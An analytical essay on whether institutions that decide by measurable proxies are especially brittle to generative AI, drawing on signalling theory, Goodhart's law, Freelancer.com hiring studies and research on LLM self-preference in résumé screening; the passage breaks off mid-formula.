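# Are institutions that run on proxies the most brittle to AI?

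## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Institutions often have to make decisions about things they cannot see. An employer cannot see how well an applicant will work before hiring them, and a university cannot directly see what a student has learnt. They rely instead on things they can measure, such as a cover letter or a grade. Until recently, a good letter or essay took time and thought to write. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, now produces either in seconds at almost no cost.

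One view is that AI most endangers institutions that had already replaced human judgement with measurable proxies. An organisation that decides by score has little to fall back on once anyone can obtain a good score, and AI may then stop it from serving its purpose or let others capture it. Organisations where people still look at each case should hold up better. The claim also bears on the argument, known as gradual disempowerment, that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their participation.

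The claim is plausible, but institutions that rely on scores often, though not always, share other features that could be the real weakness. They assess work that people produced out of their sight, receive that work from large numbers of strangers, and learn late or never whether they chose well.

### Terms

A **proxy** is a measurable stand-in that an institution uses to decide about something it cannot observe directly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of people who care about health and count their steps, or care about good research and count citations. The measure only partly captures what people value. The economist Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, similarly described a labour market where jobs go to people on the basis of "imperfect indicators or surrogates" for what they can do.

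**Judgement** is a decision by a person who weighs the particular case and may depart from the measure. A landlord who rejects every applicant with a credit score under 600 uses a proxy, but one who accepts such an applicant after hearing that they missed payments during a long illness uses judgement. The two are often mixed. A professor uses judgement to grade an essay, and an employer who later sees only the grade relies on a proxy.

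An institution is **brittle** if its decisions are liable to become much worse when AI makes what it measures easy to produce, before it changes its rules. For example, a newspaper might pick its trainees by a mailed essay. If chatbots lead it to pick badly for a year, it was brittle, even if it recovers the next year by having candidates write in the newsroom.

An institution is **hollowed out** if it still runs its procedures and issues decisions, but these no longer serve its purpose. For example, a language school is hollowed out if it keeps awarding the same certificates for homework written by chatbots, since the holders may not speak the language. An institution is **captured** if whoever controls the AI that writes or scores the material it receives also steers its decisions. If a school buys its essay marking from a software company, that company can change which pupils pass by altering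 its software. Unlike capture, which puts somebody in control, hollowing out can happen without anyone wanting it or gaining from it.

AI can reach an institution by an **outside route**, when students, users or applicants use it to produce what the institution measures, or by an **inside route**, when the institution uses it in place of its own assessors. For example, a student might have a chatbot write an essay (the outside route), and the university might have a model mark it (the inside route). If both happen, the essay may be written and marked without anyone having thought about it.

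Finally, **unsupervised work** is work submitted for assessment that nobody watched its author produce, such as a take-home essay or a grant proposal. Whether work is supervised is separate from whether the institution assesses it by proxy or by judgement, and confusing the two causes much of the difficulty in testing the claim.

### Why institutions adopt proxies

The spread of numbers suggests that they have some advantage over judgement. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers*, and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), that institutions insist on impersonal rules largely in response to distrust. People in a close group can rely on unwritten knowledge because they know one another. Outsiders cannot check that knowledge, but they can check, or at least compare, a number, which is why Porter calls quantification "a technology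 of distance".

American accountants are one of Porter's examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading members of the profession argued that figures alone are never informative enough and often mislead, and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional interpretation. They largely lost the argument and had to give up much of their discretion, because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts if there were no uniform standards. Porter reads this as a sign of the profession's weakness, since a profession that is vulnerable to outside pressure has to point to its rules when one with higher standing could ask the public to trust its opinion.

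The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, followed a similar course. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction began. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, attacked its figures in Congress. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods and reached contradictory results about a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two fought over it for more than a decade. Uniform methods of cost-benefit analysis grew out of such conflicts. They replaced a patronage system in which members of Congress eager to win projects for their own districts asked few questions about the Corps's calculations, so the alternative to a proxy is not always wise and disinterested judgement.

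Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a later wave of measurement in *The Audit Society*. According to LSE, Power found that governments had moved away from direct control and towards regulators and organisations' own internal checks, and that organisations adopted quantitative performance measures to become "auditable". In such cases an institution needed numbers that would satisfy an inspector, and it could go a long time without asking whether they also improved decisions.

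There is still a good case for proxies, which Porter makes in discussing income tax. A tax authority could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, or let experts decide what each person pays, and Porter allows that the experts might even do a better job than the rules. But citizens would plead hardship, treatment would vary sharply from place to place, and people would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power. A fixed rule treats like cases alike and gives a person who objects something definite to appeal to. Neth points out that proxies also make decisions possible when the true value is too complicated to measure. Oliver Braganza, a researcher interviewed in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), goes further and calls proxies unavoidable, since people, animals and machines all have to decide on incomplete information.

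This history makes the claim harder to test. If institutions turn to proxies when outsiders distrust them and when they deal with strangers at a distance, those that rely on proxies also differ from the rest in other ways. Simply comparing a mass recruiter with a small workshop that hires through friends would mix up the effect of the proxy with the effects of size and trust.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

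**Goodhart's law** is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people gain by scoring well on it. A proxy usually tracks the goal when an institution adopts it, but rewards can then weaken that link. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The more familiar version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) argued that the auditing of British universities had come to endanger the work it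 was supposed to check.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at around the same time. **Campbell's law** holds that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. In a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to how much they raised the test scores of children who had fallen behind. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. Closer supervision during the test would not have helped, since the children knew those answers. The University of Bonn interview describes an older case, in which the colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. People began releasing tailless rats to breed, and even set up rat farms.

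How much damage follows depends on the circumstances, and mathematical work has gone some way towards saying when. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measured score M as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the goal and the score. An institution that accepts only people who score above a pass mark selects for high M and hopes to get high G. Suppose that merit and discrepancy both follow bell curves, and that merit varies more than the discrepancy does. Average merit among those who pass then keeps rising as the pass mark rises, although differences in score among the people at the very top say less and less about differences in merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law. To put numbers on their formula, let the two be independent, with a variance of 3 for merit and 1 for the discrepancy. Each further point on an already high pass mark then adds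 about 0.75 points of average merit. If the variance of the discrepancy doubles to 2, the gain falls to 0.6, which is worse but far from useless.

They also construct a case with a very different result, in which very large discrepancies are much more common than very high merit and tend to go with low merit. An extreme score then most probably comes from an extreme discrepancy, so raising the pass mark drives the average merit of those who pass towards zero. Applied to AI, these results imply that the harm depends on who gets the help. An equal improvement for every applicant would not change their ranking, while large gains for the weakest applicants could place them above stronger ones.

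Neth is concerned with proxies that leave out part of what people value. In a simple example with two valued things, maximizing one and ignoring the other gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. By the same reasoning, a crude measure may still help an institution whose decisions were poor to begin with, and would harm only one whose decisions were better.

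In most of these cases people put real effort into the wrong thing. The contractors in Texarkana did teach, and the residents of Hanoi did breed rats. Generative AI creates a different problem because it removes the need for that effort.

### How a letter stops informing: a worked example

Some proxies are informative because they are hard to produce. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how this works in hiring. Employers see some characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age or sex, and others that applicants can change at a cost, such as education. Spence calls the first kind indices and the second signals. Employers can use a signal to tell applicants apart only if it costs the less productive ones more. Otherwise everyone faces the same incentive and makes the same choice. The cost may be money, time or mental strain. A **costly signal** is an action that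 is informative because it costs more for people who are less able or less committed.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers get y* if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell what each worker is worth, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive.

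The same reasoning applies to a tailored cover letter. Suppose that half of all applicants are able and half are less able, and that applicants who write a letter specially for the job receive a premium worth 4. Writing the letter takes time and effort worth 2 to an able applicant and 6 to a less able one. An able applicant would gain 2 by writing and a less able one would lose 2, so only able applicants write. An employer who picks someone who wrote a letter therefore always gets an able worker. AI then reduces the time and effort to 0.5 for everyone.

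| Situation | Able: cost and net gain | Less able: cost and net gain | Who takes part | Chance that a participant is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter before AI | 2, gain of 2 | 6, loss of 2 | Only the able | 100% |
| Letter, AI cuts both costs to 0.5 | 0.5, gain of 3.5 | 0.5, gain of 3.5 | Everyone | 50% |
| Letter, AI halves both costs | 1, gain of 3 | 3, gain of 1 | Everyone | 50% |
| Supervised test | 2, gain of 2 | 6, loss of 2 | Only the able | 100% |

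When both costs are 0.5, applicants who write letters are no more likely to be able than applicants picked at random. The employer learns nothing from the letters, even if they are better written than ever. Economists have since used data from the job platform Freelancer.com to look for this effect in a real market.

The effect is less obvious when AI halves both costs. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) distinguishes this case from the one in which AI makes the costs equal and the signal collapses. After halving, some difference in cost remains, so the signal keeps some of its power but can no longer support such large rewards. A premium separates the two groups only if it is above the cost to the able and below the cost to the less able. In the example above, any premium between 2 and 6 worked before AI. After the halving, only a premium between 1 and 3 does, so the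 existing premium of 4 leads both groups to write the letter. An employer could make the letter informative again by lowering the premium into that range. If both costs are 0.5, no premium can separate the groups.

The last row of the table matters most for the claim. Suppose the employer replaces the letter with a supervised, in-person test without AI, and preparing for it again costs able applicants 2 and the others 6. Because supervision has restored the difference in cost, only the able find it worthwhile to prepare, and the employer's accuracy returns to 100%. Yet the test is as much a proxy as the letter was, since a score still stands in for an ability that the employer cannot see, and reading it takes no judgement.

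However, the test does not replace everything that the letter conveyed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as sending an unsolicited e-mail to an employer. Such an e-mail used to signal interest, because nobody would research and write a hundred of them. It was also what computer scientists call a proof of knowledge, because a person who did not understand the industry could not have written it. AI undermines the e-mail as evidence of both. A supervised test can restore the evidence of knowledge, but it provides little evidence of whether the applicant wants this job rather than any other.

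Their account of proofs of knowledge also helps explain why some forms of assessment should be sturdier than others. A sound procedure lets an honest person succeed and makes it very unlikely that a pretender will. Interaction makes this easier because the examiner can base each question on the last answer, whereas the writer of a proof must anticipate every question. An oral examination has this advantage over an essay, but only if the candidate has no machine to consult. Wojtowicz and DeDeo list the technical interview among the practices at risk for this reason.

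The paper's argument is theoretical, and the experimental evidence it cites is about apologies. People rated an apology as less sincere and were less willing to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI, but not when the writer had used it only for light help with spelling and grammar. This fits the idea that readers look for effort, but it does not show that employers or universities choose worse as a result.

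Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the losses to fall mainly on people who have no other way to establish their credibility. A student in a country without working accreditation could once reach a busy professor with a thoughtful e-mail. If anyone can generate an equivalent e-mail, the professor has no reason to answer it, while a student from a well-known university can still rely on its reputation. In Spence's terms, an employer who has lost a signal still has the indices, which include characteristics that nobody should use in hiring.

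Losing a signal can make everyone better off, including those who used it. If half the workers in Spence's example are less productive and half are more productive, everyone earns 1.5 without signalling. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend so much on education that they keep less than 1.5. Brittleness refers to a fall in the quality of an institution's decisions, which can therefore happen without a fall in welfare.

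### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

If an institution begins to choose badly after AI arrives, the claim attributes this to its reliance on proxies as such. If the claim is right, institutions that apply a measure mechanically should suffer more than those whose staff may depart from it, even when their work is equally exposed to AI. Supervised proxies should suffer as well as unsupervised ones. It would count heavily against the claim if a machine-scored examination in a supervised room stayed accurate while a panel of experts, free to use their own judgement, could no longer tell good take-home essays from bad.

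An alternative explanation is that institutions are brittle where they rely on unsupervised work that was informative because it took effort. The computer scientist Liberatore, in *Don't make me tap the sign*, states a broad version of this, that every system that depends on "a legible signal of human effort" will break to some degree, from problem sets and letters of reference to lawsuits. Liberatore offers this as an opinion, without evidence, but it has testable consequences. Damage should depend on whether anyone watched the work and whether AI can do it. Judgement should offer little protection when an assessor has only the finished text. Work that an institution wants for its own sake should be an exception. For example, a shop that needs a leaflet translated need not care how much effort the translation took if it can check the result. The explanation would be weakened if unsupervised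 essays went on predicting later performance as well as before, or if supervised tests became worse predictors just as fast as the essays did.

The two explanations agree about many cases and disagree about others, as the following examples show.

| | Nobody watched the work | Someone watched the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision by proxy** | A cut-off applied to grades for take-home essays | A cut-off applied to scores in an invigilated examination |
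| **Decision by judgement** | An editor choosing among essays sent in by strangers | A head chef watching an applicant cook for an evening |

If reliance on proxies is the weakness, the cases in the top row should fail and those in the bottom row should hold. If unsupervised work is the weakness, the cases in the left-hand column should fail and those in the right-hand column should hold. The cut-off for take-home essays should fail either way, so its failure would do little to identify the cause. The invigilated examination and the editor are more informative because each should fail under only one of the two explanations.

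Another explanation is that AI lets people submit as much as they like, while reviewers' hours are fixed. In the letter example, the number of letters doubles as soon as the less able begin to write. A panel that had an hour for each of 100 proposals has twenty minutes for each of 300, and may begin to skim or use cruder proxies, even if every proposal is honest. If this is the main problem, institutions that charge a fee or limit submissions should hold up well, and expert judgement should be especially vulnerable because it takes the most time. A decline in accuracy without a rise in submissions would count against this explanation. University courses are a useful check, since the number of essays depends on enrolment and not on how easy the essays are to write.

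The remaining explanation is slow feedback. In Spence's model, employers hire, observe how people perform, revise their beliefs about what a signal means and adjust the wages they offer. An employer who finds that letter-writers are now no better than average will stop paying a premium of 4 for them, and once the premium drops below 0.5 nobody will bother to write. How quickly the error is corrected depends on how soon the employer sees results. A restaurant learns within days whether its new cook is any good, but a foundation may wait ten years to find out whether a research project was worth funding, and it may never find out about the projects it turned down. Spence also noticed that when some kinds of people stop applying, employers get no data that could prove their beliefs about those people wrong. Public institutions also seldom risk going out of business. Braganza, in the University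 of Bonn interview, names competition between firms as one of the things that limit the failure of proxies, because a firm that follows a bad measure for long enough will close.

Slow feedback would better explain why an institution stays in trouble than why it got into trouble. If the speed of feedback is decisive, institutions that quickly see the results of their choices should recover after a short disturbance, whatever they measure, and the hollowed-out ones should be those that never see results. Evidence against this explanation would include institutions with quick feedback that failed to adapt, or institutions with slow feedback that changed their rules promptly because their staff saw the problem coming.

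These explanations could all be true. Letters that take little effort to write could start the trouble, the number of them could spread it, and slow feedback could make it last. Separating the explanations requires comparing cases that differ in one respect and are otherwise much alike. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group, which removes trends common to both. The outcome also has to be something other than the proxy. A rise in average grades after 2022 might mean that students learnt more, that teachers marked more generously or that chatbots wrote the essays. A weaker connection between grades and later outcomes, such as supervised examination results or job performance, would reveal a loss of decision quality.

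The inside route needs its own test, and the claim starts out stronger here. Supervising applicants doesn't stop an institution from handing its own decisions to a machine. An institution that has reduced a decision to a rule has made it easy to automate, and its staff may have little standing to object, like the accountants whose duties had shrunk to applying standard categories. But Porter adds that even routine accounting conceals many small acts of judgement, and an institution may discover what those were only after the people who performed them have left. If proxies do make capture easier, institutions that already decided by formula should have handed assessment to AI sooner and more completely than those that relied on discretion, and should find it harder to notice when the supplier's system changes. If both kinds hand over assessment at the same rate whenever the workload becomes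 too heavy, volume is the better explanation on the inside route too.

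## Written job applications on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is an online market where people and firms hire remote workers for short digital jobs, such as repairing a website. It is a good test of the cover-letter example because its records show what applicants wrote, how long they took, what they charged, whom the employer chose and how the job turned out. The economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) used these records in *Making Talk Cheap* to study coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their sample covers about 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

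### How employers chose

An employer posts a job description. Workers apply with a bid, the price they want for the whole job, and a written proposal, which averaged 89 words before ChatGPT. The platform ranks the applications by a reputation score that depends mostly on past work and reviews, and not on the price or the text. The employer looks through the list, may message a few applicants, and hires one applicant or nobody. Afterwards, the employer and the worker rate each other.

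Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The average job in the sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers' clicks suggest that they considered only about 12 of them before and 17 after. Nearly all applications came from workers who had never worked for that employer, so a proposal that clearly showed its writer had read the job description could make a difference.

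Galdin and Silbert started looking at the data in January 2022. According to the Tuck School of Business, they had already noticed that workers with specific, detailed proposals tended to get the job. This gave them reason to think that proposals mattered before ChatGPT could write them.

### Measuring tailoring and effort

To measure how well a proposal fitted a job, Galdin and Silbert gave both texts to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. The model answered nine questions about the proposal with a 0, 1 or 2. Five of them concern tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four concern general quality, including relevant experience and clear English. Tailoring counts double:

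score = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

The score runs from 0 to 18. For example, a proposal with 6 of the 10 tailoring points and 4 of the 8 general points scores about 10.3. A proposal that is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker gets no tailoring points. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

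The measure of effort is the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. This measure is rough, since a worker may have been doing something else during that time. About 40% of the applications from before ChatGPT also have no usable time.

### What a tailored proposal was worth

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored proposals. Galdin and Silbert compared applicants while adjusting for price, reputation, country and time of arrival. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored (about three points on the scale) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average winning bid was $113. Points for general quality made no detectable difference.

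Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring. Among workers who were hired, those whose proposals scored three points higher on tailoring were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The text mattered mostly as a sign of the time a worker had chosen to spend on it. A given worker's proposals were more tailored when the worker spent longer on them, and the link between tailoring and five-star completion weakened by 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort. When they also allowed for some workers writing faster than others, they could no longer detect a link.

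In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile at the click of a button. Employers cannot see who has used it. The average proposal score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the last months of the sample, and proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

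Employers' willingness to pay for a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring fell from $26 to $15. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star completion. The later sample of completed jobs is much smaller, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The effort workers put into an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer recognise the more diligent workers by their proposals.

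The remaining $15 is puzzling, because employers were still paying for tailoring that no longer predicted how well the job would go. Some may not have adjusted to the change, or tailoring may still indicate something that star ratings don't measure. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was much less informative.

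### Simulating a market without signals

Other things changed between 2021 and 2024, including the kinds of task that people outsource. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market. Each worker in it has an ability, a, and a cost, c, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. The worker chooses a bid, b, and an amount of effort, e, to put into the proposal. A successful applicant gains b − c, but every applicant bears the cost of effort:

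cost of effort = e² / (2 × exp(a))

More able workers therefore find it easier to put in effort, as in Spence's theory. Employers see the bid, a few facts about the worker, such as reputation and country, and the proposal. Proposals that took more effort tend to be more tailored. Employers hire whoever seems to offer the best combination of ability and price.

The records do not contain workers' abilities or costs, so Galdin and Silbert inferred both from what workers did. They first estimated how much a higher bid or more effort changed a worker's chance of getting the job. They then assumed workers had made the best choice available to them. Suppose two workers would gain equally from spending a little longer on their proposals, but one stops after one minute and the other after two. Under the formula above, a given amount of effort must be half as burdensome for the second worker, which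 implies greater ability. Finally, they calculated how much ability employers could expect from a worker who sent a given proposal and, from employers' choices, how much employers would pay for that ability. All of these estimates used data from before ChatGPT, because the method only works if proposals are informative.

By these estimates, employers valued an extra standard deviation of ability at $52. Proposals were a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. Workers' reputation, country and time of arrival together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, perhaps because they had better uses for their time.

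Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Workers could compete only on price, and employers had to guess ability from the other facts. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. The effect on a worker depended on cost as well as ability:

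| Change in the simulated chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth of ability | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lost the most. They could charge more when their proposals showed they were worth it, but without that evidence they just looked expensive. Less able workers with high costs had the largest percentage gain, though from a low starting point, because employers could no longer tell them from able workers.

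Nobody has observed these changes in the real market. "Ability" in the model is whatever makes it easier to put effort into a proposal and is also valuable to employers, and it may not match the result of a coding test. The simulation also removes the whole signal, although real employers still gave it some weight, and it keeps the number of applicants at the earlier level. Some accounts have blurred the distinction between simulated and observed changes. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reported that wages on the platform "are now an estimated 5% lower". In *When trusted signals collapse*, the researcher Stafford described the 19% and 14% as changes that had followed the arrival of LLMs. Stafford also wrote that employers lose out too, but the simulation does not show this.

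The actual records show smaller or less certain changes. The share of jobs for which employers hired someone was 3% lower after ChatGPT than before, and the share completed was 1% lower. The average winning bid fell by almost 5%, but this simple comparison also reflects everything else that changed over three and a half years.

### Who bears the loss

Surplus is what people gain from a deal beyond the least they would have accepted. In the simulation, workers' total surplus falls by 4%, employers' rises by less than 1%, and the combined surplus falls by only 1%. Workers save the time they used to spend writing, and the less able find more work, so the most able lose the most. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

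Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for the more valuable jobs, or trial contracts in which a worker does the first 10% of a job before the employer commits to the rest. Employers would have to spend time or money on these measures, and on average they have lost nothing that would prompt them to do so, which weakens the pressure to repair the market. Able workers have lost a great deal, but they cannot make employers adopt these measures.

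Employers would still profit from a cheap and reliable test of ability if they value one standard deviation of it at $52. But most of these jobs pay little more than $100, and an hour of interviews could use up the whole benefit. Freelancer.com could change the rules for everyone, but it introduced the writing tool itself and includes it in paid memberships. Institutions outside such markets may have more to lose, because a university that admits less able students or a foundation that funds weaker research can't count on a lower price to make up for it.

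The simulation also leaves out the harm to employers who still trust tailored proposals after the proposals have stopped being informative, and so overpay for some workers. It compares two settled markets in which employers know how informative a proposal is. Brittleness is about the period before employers adjust, so it matters how long that period lasted.

### What happened when the writing tool arrived

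In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, the economists Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023, the months around the tool's introduction. The applications were for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's words matched those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the other workers could serve as the less exposed group in a difference-in-differences comparison.

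Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic improved the most. These estimates assume that the effect of GPT-4, a more capable model OpenAI had released a month earlier, had levelled off by then. Workers with access may also have received slightly more callbacks (private messages from employers), but this result is fragile.

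The effect on the whole market was much clearer. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters, but the link with callbacks also weakened by 36% for letters written without it, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers could not know how a letter had been written, so they became more sceptical of all letters. Some workers who didn't use the tool were probably using ChatGPT instead, so the 36% is not purely a loss to people who wrote their own letters. But those people must also have been affected, because they could not show that they had done the work themselves.

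Employers reacted within the first month. Those who had already hired in the same field cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and the others cut it by just over a quarter. Few employers on the platform hire often enough to learn from repeated bad choices. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers without that hiring experience may have relied on news about AI or on the unusual number of polished letters they received. Fast feedback therefore seems to explain only part of why employers reacted so quickly.

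The number of applications doubled over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied, but Cui and colleagues saw no large rise when the tool arrived, possibly because the platform limits how many bids each worker can make in a month. A flood of applications can make an employer's task harder, but it wasn't needed for the letters to become uninformative and lose much of their value.

Interviews, hires and completed jobs remained as common as before, and neither average bids nor average winning bids changed noticeably. These results are hard to reconcile with a 5% fall in wages, at least in the first five months. They are more consistent with the simulated change in who gets hired, because the number of completed jobs can stay steady even if the ability of the people completing them changes. The simulated fall in hiring was also small enough that it would be hard to see on a chart.

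Cui and colleagues think employers turned to evidence other than the cover letter. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, though the link with job offers did not change significantly. Reputation may be a poor substitute for the letter, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it reveals little of the ability that proposals used to signal. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Siddiq and Zhang found that the hiring advantage of freelancers with stronger credentials, reputations and profiles narrowed by 6.2% after ChatGPT and by 10.3% by early 2026. In the types of job most exposed to AI, cheaper workers won more contracts. The data cannot show why, but clients may care less about who does a job if AI can do much of it.

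Reliance on reputation is also hard on newcomers. Of the workers who applied for coding jobs before ChatGPT, 71% applied at least once when they had never won a job on the platform. An able newcomer could then make up for the lack of a record with a carefully written proposal. The difficulty for newcomers fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's expectation that people with no other way to establish their credibility will lose most.

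### Was the letter a proxy?

Employers never saw the tailoring score, which the researchers created for their study. They read proposals, weighed them against price and reviews, sometimes talked to the applicants and were free to choose anyone. Cui and colleagues checked whether employers applied something like a pass mark for tailoring and found that they generally did not, since the chance of a callback rose gradually from the least to the most tailored letters. By the definitions used so far, employers were mostly using judgement, with the letter as evidence, rather than treating tailoring as a proxy for ability.

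An employer with 60 applications and little time may still have followed a simple habit, such as skipping anyone who had clearly not read the post, which would be close to using a proxy. Some evidence suggests that recruiters read with more discrimination. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that LLMs improved cover letters without winning applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standardised passages that matter less. On Freelancer.com, the parts of a proposal specific to the job had impressed employers, and the tool could write those too.

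This case helps test whether the main weakness to AI is reliance on proxies or reliance on unsupervised work. Employers who read each letter and decided for themselves should have been fairly safe under the first explanation but not the second. The letters stopped being informative, which counts against the claim that institutions that run on proxies are the most brittle. Careful reading could not help much, because most of what a letter revealed had come from the effort the applicant put into writing it.

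The reputation score makes the claim look even weaker. It is also a proxy, a number the platform calculates by formula, but employers relied on it more when the letters stopped being a useful signal. The score summarises jobs that other employers had paid for and reviewed, which a worker can't produce with a writing tool alone.

One advantage of judgement was that employers could stop trusting tailored letters without rewriting a rule, and many began to do so within weeks. A company that awarded fixed points for tailoring would have kept rewarding AI-written letters until it revised the scheme. On this evidence, judgement did little to keep the letters informative but probably shortened how long they misled employers. Measuring that benefit would require a similar market in which a formula scored the letters, and neither study had one.

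## How employers responded: AI screening and AI interviews

Employers who learn less from written applications can have AI read them, or rely more on other evidence, such as interviews. AI screening is already common. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of US firms, and at least 94% of Fortune 500 companies, use AI-based tools somewhere in recruitment. AI screening could lead to capture if the AI's supplier influences who gets a job. It could also improve hiring if the people it replaces were choosing badly.

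### Screening models that favour their own writing

LLMs tend to favour their own writing, which is known as self-preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this could affect who gets an interview. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before LLMs were in common use and removed the opening summary of each applicant's experience and aims. A model wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé, then compared it with the original and picked the stronger one.

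The measure of self-preference is a difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the other summary)

A score of zero means no preference, and a score of 100% means the model always picks its own summary. A high score might only show that the model writes better than most job seekers, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models still scored between 67% and 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it picks its own summary in about 91 of every 100 pairs of similar quality. The smallest models had little or no self-preference. Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs without telling them who had written what. The three models in this part of the study tended to pick their own summaries even when people thought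 the human-written ones were better.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with the original summary and once with one written by the model. The model then chose four of the ten résumés. Those with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The two versions of each candidate differed only in wording, but real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, so style should matter less in real hiring.

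This is a form of capture. An applicant can get ahead by using the same model as the employer, without being any better at the job. The company that supplies the model can change which applicants reach an interview by retraining it, even if nobody there intends to, and the employer may never notice. If many employers use the same model, the same applicants could lose out at all of them.

But the advantage of using exactly the right model may be small. When choosing between their own summaries and each other's, DeepSeek-V3 somewhat preferred its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's. The comparisons based on human ratings found no reliable self-preference between models. Applicants who write without AI therefore probably lose the most, and those who use any good model may get most of the benefit. These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

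Xu and colleagues tried two remedies for the model's self-preference. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones that had little self-preference.

| Screening model | Original self-preference | Told to ignore who wrote it | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
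| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote reduced self-preference more, but that does not necessarily mean it led to better choices. A panel that tossed a coin would have no self-preference, and in this panel the two weakest models can outvote the strongest. Employers could avoid much of the problem by not scoring the summary, since it contains fewer checkable facts than the rest of the résumé.

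### How well people judge written pitches

How much an employer loses by using a biased model depends on how well people did the same job. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, studied how accurately people can pick out experts from what they write, and how this changes when the writers have ChatGPT. They began with a mathematical model in which the quality of a pitch, s, is

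s = a + e + G × g + ε

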